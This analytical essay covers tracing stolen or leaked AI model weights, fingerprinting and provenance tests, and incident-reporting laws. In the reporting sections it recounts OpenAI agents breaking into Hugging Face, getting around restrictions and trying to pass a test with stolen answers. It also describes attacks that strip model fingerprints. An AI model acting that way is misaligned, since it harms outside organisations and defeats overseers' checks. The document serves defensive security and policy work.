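Three leaks show how quickly investigators lose track of copies. In October 2022, NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and generating images, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. Its code and image models were soon circulating on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users pass on pieces of the files they download. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

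The developers had different evidence for tracing the source of the leaks, but none of it gave them a list of the people who had downloaded the models afterwards. NovelAI could examine its own repositories. Meta had a list of the people it had approved, though any of them could have shared the files or lost control of an account. Mistral could recognise its own model, and Mensch said that the leaked copy had a watermark, a planted feature that helps identify it.

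None of the three could get the copies back. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies of LLaMA kept circulating, and within about a week of the leak a programmer had published software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. Mistral was more relaxed, and Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader consider crediting the company. That response was easier to choose for an older model than it would be for one with dangerous hacking abilities.

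The first hours matter most for finding everyone who has a copy. If the number of copies doubles every two hours, one copy becomes four after four hours and about 4,000 after a day. A hosting site that acts within those first hours might still identify everyone who downloaded the file. Later, the site's download count is a poor measure of how many people have the file, because one person may download it several times and another may pass it on to hundreds of people. On BitTorrent, an investigator can collect the internet addresses of computers that are currently sharing the file, but not of those that have already finished and disconnected.

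Once many people have the weights, examining each holder is no longer worthwhile under the earlier decision rule. A known downloader certainly has a copy, but deleting it prevents almost no harm if anyone can get another. RAND similarly sees no value in securing particular copies of a model after its developer has published it.

The developer can then stop trying to list who holds the weights and instead warn people about what the model can do. For example, if the model is good at finding weaknesses in a certain kind of software, the developer should warn everyone who maintains that software. The internal investigation should still cover the same zone as before, because whoever leaked the weights may have taken something else or may still have access.

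### Who could run a private copy

If nobody has published the weights, investigators can try to narrow down the possible users by asking who has the hardware to run the model. A 1 TB model won't fit on a common type of AI server that has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. It needs two such servers, or one if somebody rounds the weights to four bits each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, two servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month.

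That excludes most individuals who would need to run the model all month, but thousands of companies, universities and government agencies could afford it, and a criminal group could use a stolen cloud account. Occasional use is much cheaper. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text). The hardware required would rule out many more suspects if the thief were offering the model to millions of customers, but someone using it for spying doesn't need to do that.

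Searching for people with the hardware to run the model can also miss people who only have a copy. A thief with no AI chips can store the weights on a cheap disk and sell them, so investigators who rule out everyone without a data centre might rule out the thief.

The skill a break-in requires is also becoming a less reliable clue to who did it. In 2026, three Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems with help from an AI model, though no one has reported that they reached the weights. RAND's levels assume that only certain attackers can get past certain defences, which would make a state the obvious suspect after a theft from a company at level 3. But investigators should hesitate to rule out a small group just because a break-in looks too difficult for one.

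A rival developer that stole the weights would save the cost of training a model. A company caught distilling a model has shown that it wants the model's abilities. But distillation lets it approximate those abilities without stealing weights, as The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* explains, so it may have less reason to risk a theft. A state might want the model for hacking, and a criminal might want to extort money from the developer without running the model.

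Suppose 10,000 organisations could run the model, and investigators judge that 200 of them also have a motive. Even if the thief is certainly one of the 200, each has only a 0.5% chance of being the thief. That is above the 0.05% threshold used earlier for reading a record, but far below the 20% needed to suspend an account. If a network record shows that the stolen data went to a server connected with one of the 200, and this makes that organisation 50 times as likely as any of the others to be the thief, its chance rises to about 20%. Almost all of the case for suspending its account would then come from the network record.

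A developer that identified the thief would still not know who the victims were. If an intelligence agency uses a stolen model to look for weaknesses in other countries' networks, its targets may have no connection to the developer and won't appear in the developer's logs. The developer could use the agency's past targets to decide whom to warn first, but it would be guessing who was affected.

Investigators have a better chance of working out who was affected if the thief rented the hardware. A cloud company that preserves the server before the thief deletes it may save the prompts and files stored there, which could name the people or companies the thief was targeting. The US State Department found its thirteenth affected account this way after the theft of Microsoft's signing key.

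## Experiments on recognising a stolen model in use

A thief who rents out a stolen model, or builds a product on it, has to let other people send it requests. An investigator can send requests too and check whether the answers look like the stolen model's. If the thief publishes the weights, the investigator can compare the file with the original. Either test could lead to a service that never appeared in the developer's storage or network logs.

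In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence an AI system leaves behind by the stage of the system's life that produced it. They point out that a theft case involves two models at different stages, so investigators have to apply the framework to each separately. On the developer's side, investigators would look for checkpoints, training records and anything the developer planted in the model. The suspect's model is already in use, and investigators may have only its answers and the host's billing logs.

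Staeves and colleagues judge that determining whether a model was stolen needs new analysis techniques at both stages, and that investigators should often treat the model itself as a last resort. That seems too pessimistic when an investigator has both sets of weights, but about right when they have only the model's answers.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

A suspicious service could be running one of three things:

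- the same weights, meaning the developer's own file, perhaps under another name;
- derived weights, which somebody made by changing that file;
- a distilled model, which has weights of its own but learned from the developer's answers.

People can derive new weights from a model by fine-tuning it, quantising it (rounding its weights to fewer bits) or merging it (blending its weights with another model's).

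Either of the first two requires the weights, while distillation requires only an account. If a developer mistakes distillation for theft, its security team may spend weeks searching storage logs for a nonexistent intruder. Mistaking theft for distillation is worse, because the team would ban some accounts and leave the intruder on its network.

### Comparing the weights

To compare weights, an investigator needs both files. Getting the suspect's file is easy if the suspect has published its model and otherwise requires the host's cooperation or a court order.

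*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models began training from the same random numbers. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, each with its own weights. The test pairs every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models were trained separately, the pairing is random, because nothing connects the 17th unit in one with the 17th in the other. If one model derives from the other, those two units usually pair up, because further training changes a unit's weights but not its position. The test then calculates how likely such an orderly pairing would be by chance.

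The main experiment used 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test picked out all 69 related pairs, and for several of them the probability of a chance match was too small for the software to represent. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent.

False alarms would be most likely between two models trained separately in the same way on the same data. Zhu and colleagues trained such a pair with different random starting numbers and data order, and compared them at four points with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 probabilities was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many results and far above the values for related models.

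Someone who understands the basic test can defeat it with changes that don't affect the model's answers. The paper offers a second version that tolerates such changes and also works on models with different architectures. This version doesn't give an exact probability, but its results were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs, as exact probabilities would be, and were almost zero for every related pair. It still recognised a model after the team replaced any one of 32 layers with a newly trained one.

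*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long further training and structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a model, can make comparisons of weights less reliable. This appears to affect some methods more than others, since Zhu and colleagues could tell which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller, pruned Llama 3.2-3B.

They also ran the basic test on Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, and found that it was related to Meta's Llama 2-70B. Miqu was a compressed copy, so the match survived quantisation in at least this case. The result also shows how a correct match could mislead. Meta had released Llama 2 for others to build on, so a suspicious model might match Mistral's only because its developer had also started from Llama 2. This problem doesn't arise for a developer that trained its model from scratch and never shared the weights.

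### Comparing the answers

Most commercial hosts don't publish their weights, so an investigator has to send prompts and study the responses. *FLIPS* (2026) distinguishes methods that use one general set of prompts for every model from methods that use prompts designed to identify a particular model. The second kind suits a theft because the investigator is looking for one model. Some of these methods also need the probability that the suspect model assigns to each possible next token, which many services don't reveal.

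*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) needs only text. It works in four steps:

1. Send the suspect and the original the same few thousand short prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess.
2. Count how often both models produce the same next token.
3. Repeat the comparison between the suspect and several unrelated control models.
4. Report a match only if the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with any of the controls.

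On two collections of public models, a test using 3,000 prompts found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree gave similar results with only 500 prompts. Using more prompts found more derived models but made the matches less reliable, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models.

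The choice of controls mattered more. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of matches were correct in the more varied collection. If all the controls are general-purpose models, for example, a medical model will look suspiciously similar to any other medical model.

The figure of 90–95% would not hold in a search of the internet, where derived models would be much rarer than in these collections. The paper got close to 100% when it tested each suspect against one named parent, which is closer to an investigator's situation after a theft. But *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative if their training data is similar. Rival frontier models learn from much of the same internet text, so this could easily happen with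 them.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice questions to look for mistakes that a suspect model shares with the original, much as a teacher who suspects copying pays more attention to shared mistakes than to shared correct answers. They choose questions that the original model gets wrong in the same way whatever order the options are in, and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in that way. They then put the best 40 questions to the suspect, each with its options in four different orders, for a total of 160 queries.

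In one example, a related model gave the same answer as the original to 32 of 40 random questions, and an unrelated model did so for 21. With the selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models in 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. The method caught 87.8% of the related pairs when set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones. In a second experiment, the team changed how each model was deployed, for example by giving it a different system prompt (the standing instructions a host adds before each conversation) or telling it to play a role. The method then caught 93.5% of related pairs at the same false positive rate.

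The four older methods in the main experiment caught only 7–19%. One of them, LLMPrint, had done far better in its own paper, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025). There, using text alone, it caught 94% of the fine-tuned versions of one model and 88% of another's. It caught 88% and 97% of their quantised versions, respectively. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.6%.

Prompt format explains part of the difference. In *Stemma*, half of the original models received plain text, while most suspects received the same questions in a chat format. The older methods did little better than guessing under those conditions. When every model received plain text, the best older method caught 82%, compared with 90% for the new method. An investigator can't choose the format a commercial service uses, so the older methods' lower figures may be more realistic. But researchers who propose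 a new method have an interest in beating the old ones, and no independent researchers have yet settled the question.

A shared set of test models makes methods easier to compare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes one benchmark, LeaFBench, with 149 versions of models altered or deployed in 13 ways, including merging, quantisation and role-playing prompts. *SetPrint* (2026) uses it to test a method that looks at how a model's answers change after a few letters in the prompt are swapped. The method needs 200 responses per model, so query costs are unlikely to stop a developer from testing one suspect.

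The small size of the models is a bigger gap in the evidence. Those in the provenance-testing paper had at most 4 billion parameters, and those in *Stemma* at most 14 billion. A frontier model also gets fewer ordinary exam questions wrong, so an investigator would need harder questions to get enough mistakes to compare.

### Using the order of the training data

Unlike outsiders, a developer knows the order of the examples in its model's training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the fact that models memorise recent training examples slightly better than early ones. The investigator measures how well the suspect model predicts each of a large sample of examples, then tests whether it predicts those from later in the developer's training run better. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no such trend.

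The paper tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of public models with 1–12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the probability of seeing a trend this strong by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less. Because the shuffling was random, the developer can calculate the false positive rate exactly instead of estimating it from control models. The method works best when the service reveals token probabilities. If it doesn't, the investigator can estimate them by querying it many more times.

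### Checking for a planted response

A developer can also prepare for a theft by training its model to give an odd, specific answer to a secret prompt. An investigator can later send that prompt to suspicious services and look for the planted answer. The test needs only the service's text replies and perhaps a handful of queries. False matches should be rare if the answer is strange enough. For example, an unrelated model would have about a 1 in 200 billion chance of producing eight particular letters if it picked each letter at random.

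The developer has to plant the response before the theft, and the stolen checkpoint has to include it. If the developer adds the response in the last week of training, a thief who took the previous week's checkpoint has a copy without it. A watermark that the developer's service adds as it writes each answer doesn't help either, because somebody running the model independently controls how it produces text, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note.

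Experiments on whether planted responses survive changes to the model give mixed results:

| Source | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) | Quantisation | Its planted responses still worked |
| *Prompt2Fingerprint* | Fine-tuning on general or medical examples | Most models kept them |
| *DNF* (2026) | Two rounds of fine-tuning | One older scheme, HashChain, fell to 0%; another, IF, stayed at 100% |
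| *KinGuard* (2026) | Merging with a mathematics model | Its own scheme stayed near 100%; a version of IF quickly disappeared |

Tests of IF have given conflicting results. *DNF* found that IF survived both fine-tuning and merging well, while *KinGuard* found it unreliable after fine-tuning and fragile under merging. The papers used different training data, and *DNF* used 5,000 examples in each round, while one of the datasets in *KinGuard* had 52,000. The amount of further training may therefore matter as much as the scheme. A developer should plant several kinds of response and test them against heavier changes than it expects a thief to make.

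Planted responses could also show where a leak began. If Mistral had given each early customer a copy with a different secret response, it could have used the leaked file alone to identify which customer's copy had leaked.

### When the host is hiding the model

Most of these experiments involve people who changed a model for ordinary reasons. A thief has a reason to hide the model's origin, and controls which prompts reach it and which of its answers users see. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the provenance-testing paper tested hosts who try to evade detection.

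*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks designed to defeat ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes. The attacks bypassed all ten completely, and the models remained useful. A scheme's success against ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against a capable thief.

A host's ability to hide a fingerprint weakens negative results much more than positive ones. Hosts have good reason to remove a fingerprint and almost none to add one, so a match is still some evidence that a service is running the stolen model. A service that shows no match may be running a different model, or its host may know how to avoid detection. Investigators who obtain the service's weights can get around some of these defences, because the host can no longer filter the model's inputs or outputs.

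### A scan of 100,000 hosted models

Suppose a developer scans 100,000 hosted models, of which 10 derive from its stolen checkpoint. The first test catches 95% of real derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A second, independent test also catches 95% but wrongly flags only 0.1%. The developer runs the second test only on models that matched the first:

| After | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
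|---|---|---|---|
| First test | About 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second test | About 9 | About 1 | 90% |

If the developer acted on the first test alone, it would accuse about 100 innocent hosts for every guilty one. After the second test, it has about ten hosts left to investigate by hand.

The first test is feasible even for 100,000 models. At 160 queries per model, the scan would take 16 million queries. Zhang and colleagues needed 38 seconds to check one model on their own hardware, so checking all 100,000 would take 44 days one after another, or less than a day with 50 checks running at once.

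The second test helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false matches are models trained on data so similar to the developer's that both tests wrongly match them. About 200 false matches would then remain, and only 4% of the final matches would be true. Checking for a planted response is a better second test than another very similar comparison of answers, because similar training data alone would not lead a model to give that response.

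A false positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to establish. The main experiment in *Stemma* had 672 unrelated pairs. Even if a test wrongly flagged none of them, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would mean four or five false matches in this scan. To support a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need to try the test on about 3,000 unrelated models without a false match. The training-order test avoids this problem. At a threshold of 1 in 100 million, only about one in a thousand scans of 100,000 unrelated models would produce a false match.

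The developer can avoid many false matches without extra testing by first excluding models that were online before the earliest possible date of the theft, since these can't derive from the stolen checkpoint. If 90,000 of the 100,000 were online by then, the first test would produce about 100 false matches instead of 1,000. The developer should still test the older services later, because a host can replace the model behind a familiar name without telling anyone.

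### What would support a public accusation

Each kind of test responds differently to the three things a service might be running:

| Test | Same weights | Derived weights | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Match | Usually a match | No match |
| Comparing answers | Match | Usually a match | Possible match |
| Planted response | Present | Often present | Normally absent |

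Only a comparison of weights clearly separates theft from distillation. Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent because its weights started from different random numbers. A planted response is the next best evidence, since a distilled model would normally learn it only if the distiller happened to send the secret prompt. The training-order test is less clear because a model trained on the developer's answers also depends indirectly on the developer's training run, so a weak trend might reflect distillation.

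The word "distillation" in a benchmark can also mislead. *Stemma* includes a version of Mistral-7B trained on answers from a DeepSeek model, and counts it as a relative of Mistral-7B, whose weights it started from. Detecting that relationship shows that the method can recognise derived weights after this kind of training, but not that it would recognise DeepSeek's model as the teacher.

If investigators have the suspect's file, they can compare hashes to distinguish an exact copy from derived weights. They can also compare the file with each of the developer's saved checkpoints. The closest checkpoint is probably the one that was taken, and the team can start searching the storage logs from the date it was saved, since nobody could have copied it earlier.

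A service can match the developer's model perfectly without having a stolen copy. It may be passing its customers' requests to the developer's own model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did with Claude. The developer can check by sending the service a prompt with a unique phrase and searching the developer's logs for it. If the phrase appears, the service is relaying requests. If it doesn't, the request may still have gone through a cloud partner or an account with zero data retention, so the developer should ask its partners before ruling out a relay.

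Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on their scores alone, because a false match could cause legal harm or damage a company's reputation. The scan supports that advice, since about one in ten of the hosts remaining after two good tests would be innocent. A match on answers justifies contacting the host privately and checking the developer's logs more closely. Before naming a company in public, a developer should have a match on the weights, or several planted responses that it lodged with an independent party before the theft. It should also have ruled out a relay, a licensed copy and a common ancestor.

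A wrongly accused company may be willing to help clear itself but not to hand its weights to a competitor. An independent laboratory could run the comparison instead. Methods such as *SELF* (2025), which compares fingerprints extracted from each model's weights, might let the laboratory keep the full files private. The accused company could also produce its own early checkpoints, training measurements and bills for computing time. A company that trained its own model should have plenty of these records, which a thief would have to forge.

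### Copies that answer no questions

Tests that rely on a model's answers only work if the tester can query the model. No scan using them will find a thief who runs the model on private machines and lets nobody else use it, or a service that admits only customers it knows. A scan that finds nothing can therefore put an upper limit on estimates of how widely the model is offered in public, but it provides almost no evidence about private use.

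Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody stole its weights, and a 10% chance that a thief would offer the model publicly. The two tests together catch about 90% of public copies. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls only from 50% to 48%. If the developer had been sure that any thief would offer the model publicly, the same result would have lowered the chance of a theft to about 9%.

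Text from a private copy may still reach the public, for example in a propaganda article or a long fraudulent email. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether a developer could recognise its model from such text without sending the model any prompts. One of their methods looks for phrases that overlap with the training data. It needs less computation than the other method but requires several hundred thousand tokens of text. The other can work with a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of its training run, perhaps 1%, several times with the data in a different order. The developer then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do.

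For a training run that cost $100 million, ten such copies would cost about $10 million. A developer could afford that for an important case, and could reuse the copies to test other texts. It would also have to rule out that the author had used the developer's service, since text from a customer's account would look like text from a stolen copy of the same model.

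## What the law requires developers to report, and whom they must tell

A developer that suspects a theft may have to decide whom to tell before it knows who has the model or what they are doing with it. It can tell a regulator, which can coordinate a response and pass the information to other agencies. It can also tell the organisations it thinks the incident affected, so that they can change their passwords and search their own logs. A public warning can reach people the developer can't identify, but the thief will also see it.

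Incident-reporting laws partly determine this decision. A legal definition of a reportable incident works like a case definition, setting a minimum zone within which the developer must report. Reporting anything outside that zone is optional.

### California: a theft counts only if somebody is hurt

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

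- access to a model's weights without permission, or their modification or exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain types;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

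A developer that knows somebody has copied its best model has nothing to report under the first item until the theft leads to an injury, and it would have to connect that injury to the stolen copy. Storage logs may show the hour of the theft, but the duty to report depends on what happens later on machines the developer can't see, which is about the hardest fact in the investigation to establish.

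The law also gives a developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, when it learns that people could soon die or be badly hurt because of a critical safety incident. This helps less than it seems to because, read literally, it covers only events that already meet the definition of such an incident. If a developer learned that a thief was about to use its model in an attack, the theft would not yet count under the first item of the definition, because nobody has been hurt. A theft that the model itself carried out by deceiving its developer might count under the fourth item.

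The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never looks for victims may never have to report. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state who was affected or how many. It may amend the report later but doesn't have to. The reporting rules also don't require it to tell the people or organisations harmed.

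The law uses a different definition for its protections of employees who report dangers. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) quotes that definition as including weight thefts that damage property. The law might therefore protect an employee who warns about a theft that the company doesn't have to report.

### New York: a shorter deadline for the same incidents

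The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and lawmakers introduced the amendment the following January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, and it too counts a weight theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

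New York sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, and up to $3 million for later violations.

The "reasonable belief" test means the state can learn of an incident before the developer is certain it happened. But the developer has to believe that every part of the definition is met, including the injury. A developer that is 95% sure somebody stole its weights but knows nothing about what the thief did next has no duty to report the theft.

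Both states had considered broader rules. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, citing the San Francisco Public Press, describes an earlier California bill that would have required reports of all incidents and a New York plan that would have covered potential risks of serious harm before any incident. Either approach would probably have worked better for weight theft, because most of what a developer can learn about a theft is available before any harm occurs.

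### The EU Code: five days for stolen weights

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, even if nobody has been injured. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets deadlines for the first report. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights. They have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious harm, for example to somebody's health or property.

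The deadline for reporting a theft is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death. This makes sense for tracing copies, which can become much harder within hours of a leak.

A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists what developers must report, including the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and the cause. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. A developer that can't yet name anyone affected could report a theft of weights first and add names in the updates. It is less clear when the developer could call the theft resolved, because it can't get the copies back even after repairing its network.

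Developers that sign the Code must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. These requirements are probably the most useful part of the Code for finding people harmed by a stolen model, since those people won't appear in the developer's logs.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. But the Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, and doesn't mention stolen weights. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue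 that a theft alone isn't reportable.

### Personal data: rules for an unknown number of people

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation should notify its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice should include, where possible, the approximate number of people and records involved. An organisation that doesn't yet know the full extent of the breach may supply the information in phases.

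Under Article 34, the organisation must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. If contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. This exception could apply to images like the 53 that OpenAI's agents uploaded, if the company can't trace the people in them and the risk to those people is high.

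Whether a theft of weights counts as a personal-data breach depends on what the weights contain. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, concluded in a 2024 opinion that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If someone could extract people's names and addresses from the stolen weights, the developer might have to notify those people. The GDPR does not require the developer to warn other people whom a thief might later defraud with the model.

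The duty to notify also falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which may not be the one that caused the breach. KQED reported that when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it was still unclear whether OpenAI's agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If they had taken personal data covered by the GDPR, Hugging Face would probably have had to report the breach, even though OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done.

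The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly points out that in the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something outside prompted it to. The firm suggests that businesses check whether their contracts require AI suppliers to notify them of incidents that start in the supplier's systems and reach their own. Such a contract could give an affected company a right to notice that SB 53 doesn't, but it would not help a company that had no dealings with the developer, like the security firm whose scanner ran Claude's package.

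The rules differ most in whom the developer must tell:

| Rule | Does a theft count if nobody is known to be hurt? | Whom the developer must tell |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Usually not | A state office, or another authority in an emergency |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the breach is serious | The EU's AI Office |
| GDPR | Only if it is also a personal-data breach | The data-protection authority, and the people whose data is at high risk |

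### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the state laws

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the research group LawAI, checks the Hugging Face break-in against the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define critical safety incidents identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or enormous property damage, and the break-in caused nothing on that scale. Only the fourth kind, which concerns deception, could still apply, and it has several conditions.

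The first is that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every means available. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in arguably meets this condition, because the test was meant to measure how well agents could hack on set tasks, not whether they would attack a real company. Last, the incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking ability adds to the risk, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident fell far short of mass injury.

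Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. The office that receives California's reports agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in hadn't met the threshold, Mission Local reported. A developer deciding whether to report a similar incident could reasonably rely on his statement, although it isn't a court ruling.

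Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition also puts the steps in the wrong order. Officials need a report to find out whether agents deceived their developer and how dangerous the incident was, but the developer must already know both to tell whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody has been harmed. A developer could then use its own storage and network logs to decide whether to report.

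California learned more by investigating OpenAI. The state says the count of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's admissions to the attorney general's office, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also accused OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state sued in November 2026 under public-nuisance and unfair-competition law. A state can evidently get information this way, but the suit came four months after the break-in, too late to help an affected organisation save its logs.

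In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description well. But the quoted proposal would require developers to monitor models, not to report what they find. It also concerns what models do to outsiders, so it would not cover an outsider who steals a model.

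### Notice within 24 hours, and the objections to it

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Anything that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident.

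Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur attack a power grid because the model's safeguards block such requests. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards. This would immediately weaken the developer's claim, so the developer would have to report the theft within a day, even if it knew of no victims.

Ortega bases the deadline on other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and airlines must report accidents immediately. These industries also report near misses. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown.

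The proposal applies only to publicly released models, so it would not cover much of what happened at OpenAI in 2026. It also gives developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim adds to the events they might have to report. Ortega suggests that the government could review each case before release to make sure it includes the important claims.

The proposed first notice needs only a brief account of events, their effects and what the developer has done about them, so a developer could complete one for a suspected weight theft and write "unknown" under victims. This addresses the most common objection to early reporting, that a developer knows too little after one day, though Ortega accepts that reporting so soon may be difficult.

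Arnold and Llerena are more concerned that urgent paperwork could take staff away from stopping the incident. They would set slower deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, and accept a simple notice first where a full report would get in the way. That seems right for incidents that are already over. After a theft of weights, the simple notice should still go out within a day or so, because an agency that hears about the theft on the 15th day has lost its best chance to help trace copies.

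An agency could also receive too many reports to read. In 2018, soon after the GDPR took effect, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was getting about 500 calls a week on its breach-reporting line. Its deputy commissioner said roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to ICO staff, that their breach didn't need reporting. But an AI agency should have far fewer false alarms to handle, because it would deal with a few frontier developers rather than organisations of every kind.

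A stricter duty might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessment. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. Anonymous totals would help the government spot trends but not warn a particular organisation, so incidents with identifiable victims need separate treatment.

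A fast report to the government doesn't help affected organisations unless somebody passes it on. The law allows California to send incident reports to the federal government and state agencies but doesn't require it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even with that information, officials might take weeks to work out whom to warn. A developer that has a list of affected organisations should contact them directly when it reports to the government.

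### How widely to send warnings

Breach notices seem to help a little. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared US states before and after they began requiring companies to disclose breaches, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. The study measured the effect of having a law, so it doesn't show how much further identity theft would have fallen if notices had gone out faster or reached more people.

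Many people don't act after a breach. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used records from volunteers' computers. Of 63 people with accounts at breached websites, only a third changed their passwords there, and 13% did so within three months of the announcement. Some may never have heard about the breach, so this doesn't show that they ignored a warning.

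Poor wording may be part of the problem. Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019), in *You 'Might' Be Affected*, examined 161 breach notices and found them long and hard to read. Many played down or obscured the chance that the reader was affected, and few explained which protective step to take first. A developer that warns everyone in a very wide zone will struggle to avoid vague wording, since it knows little about most of them.

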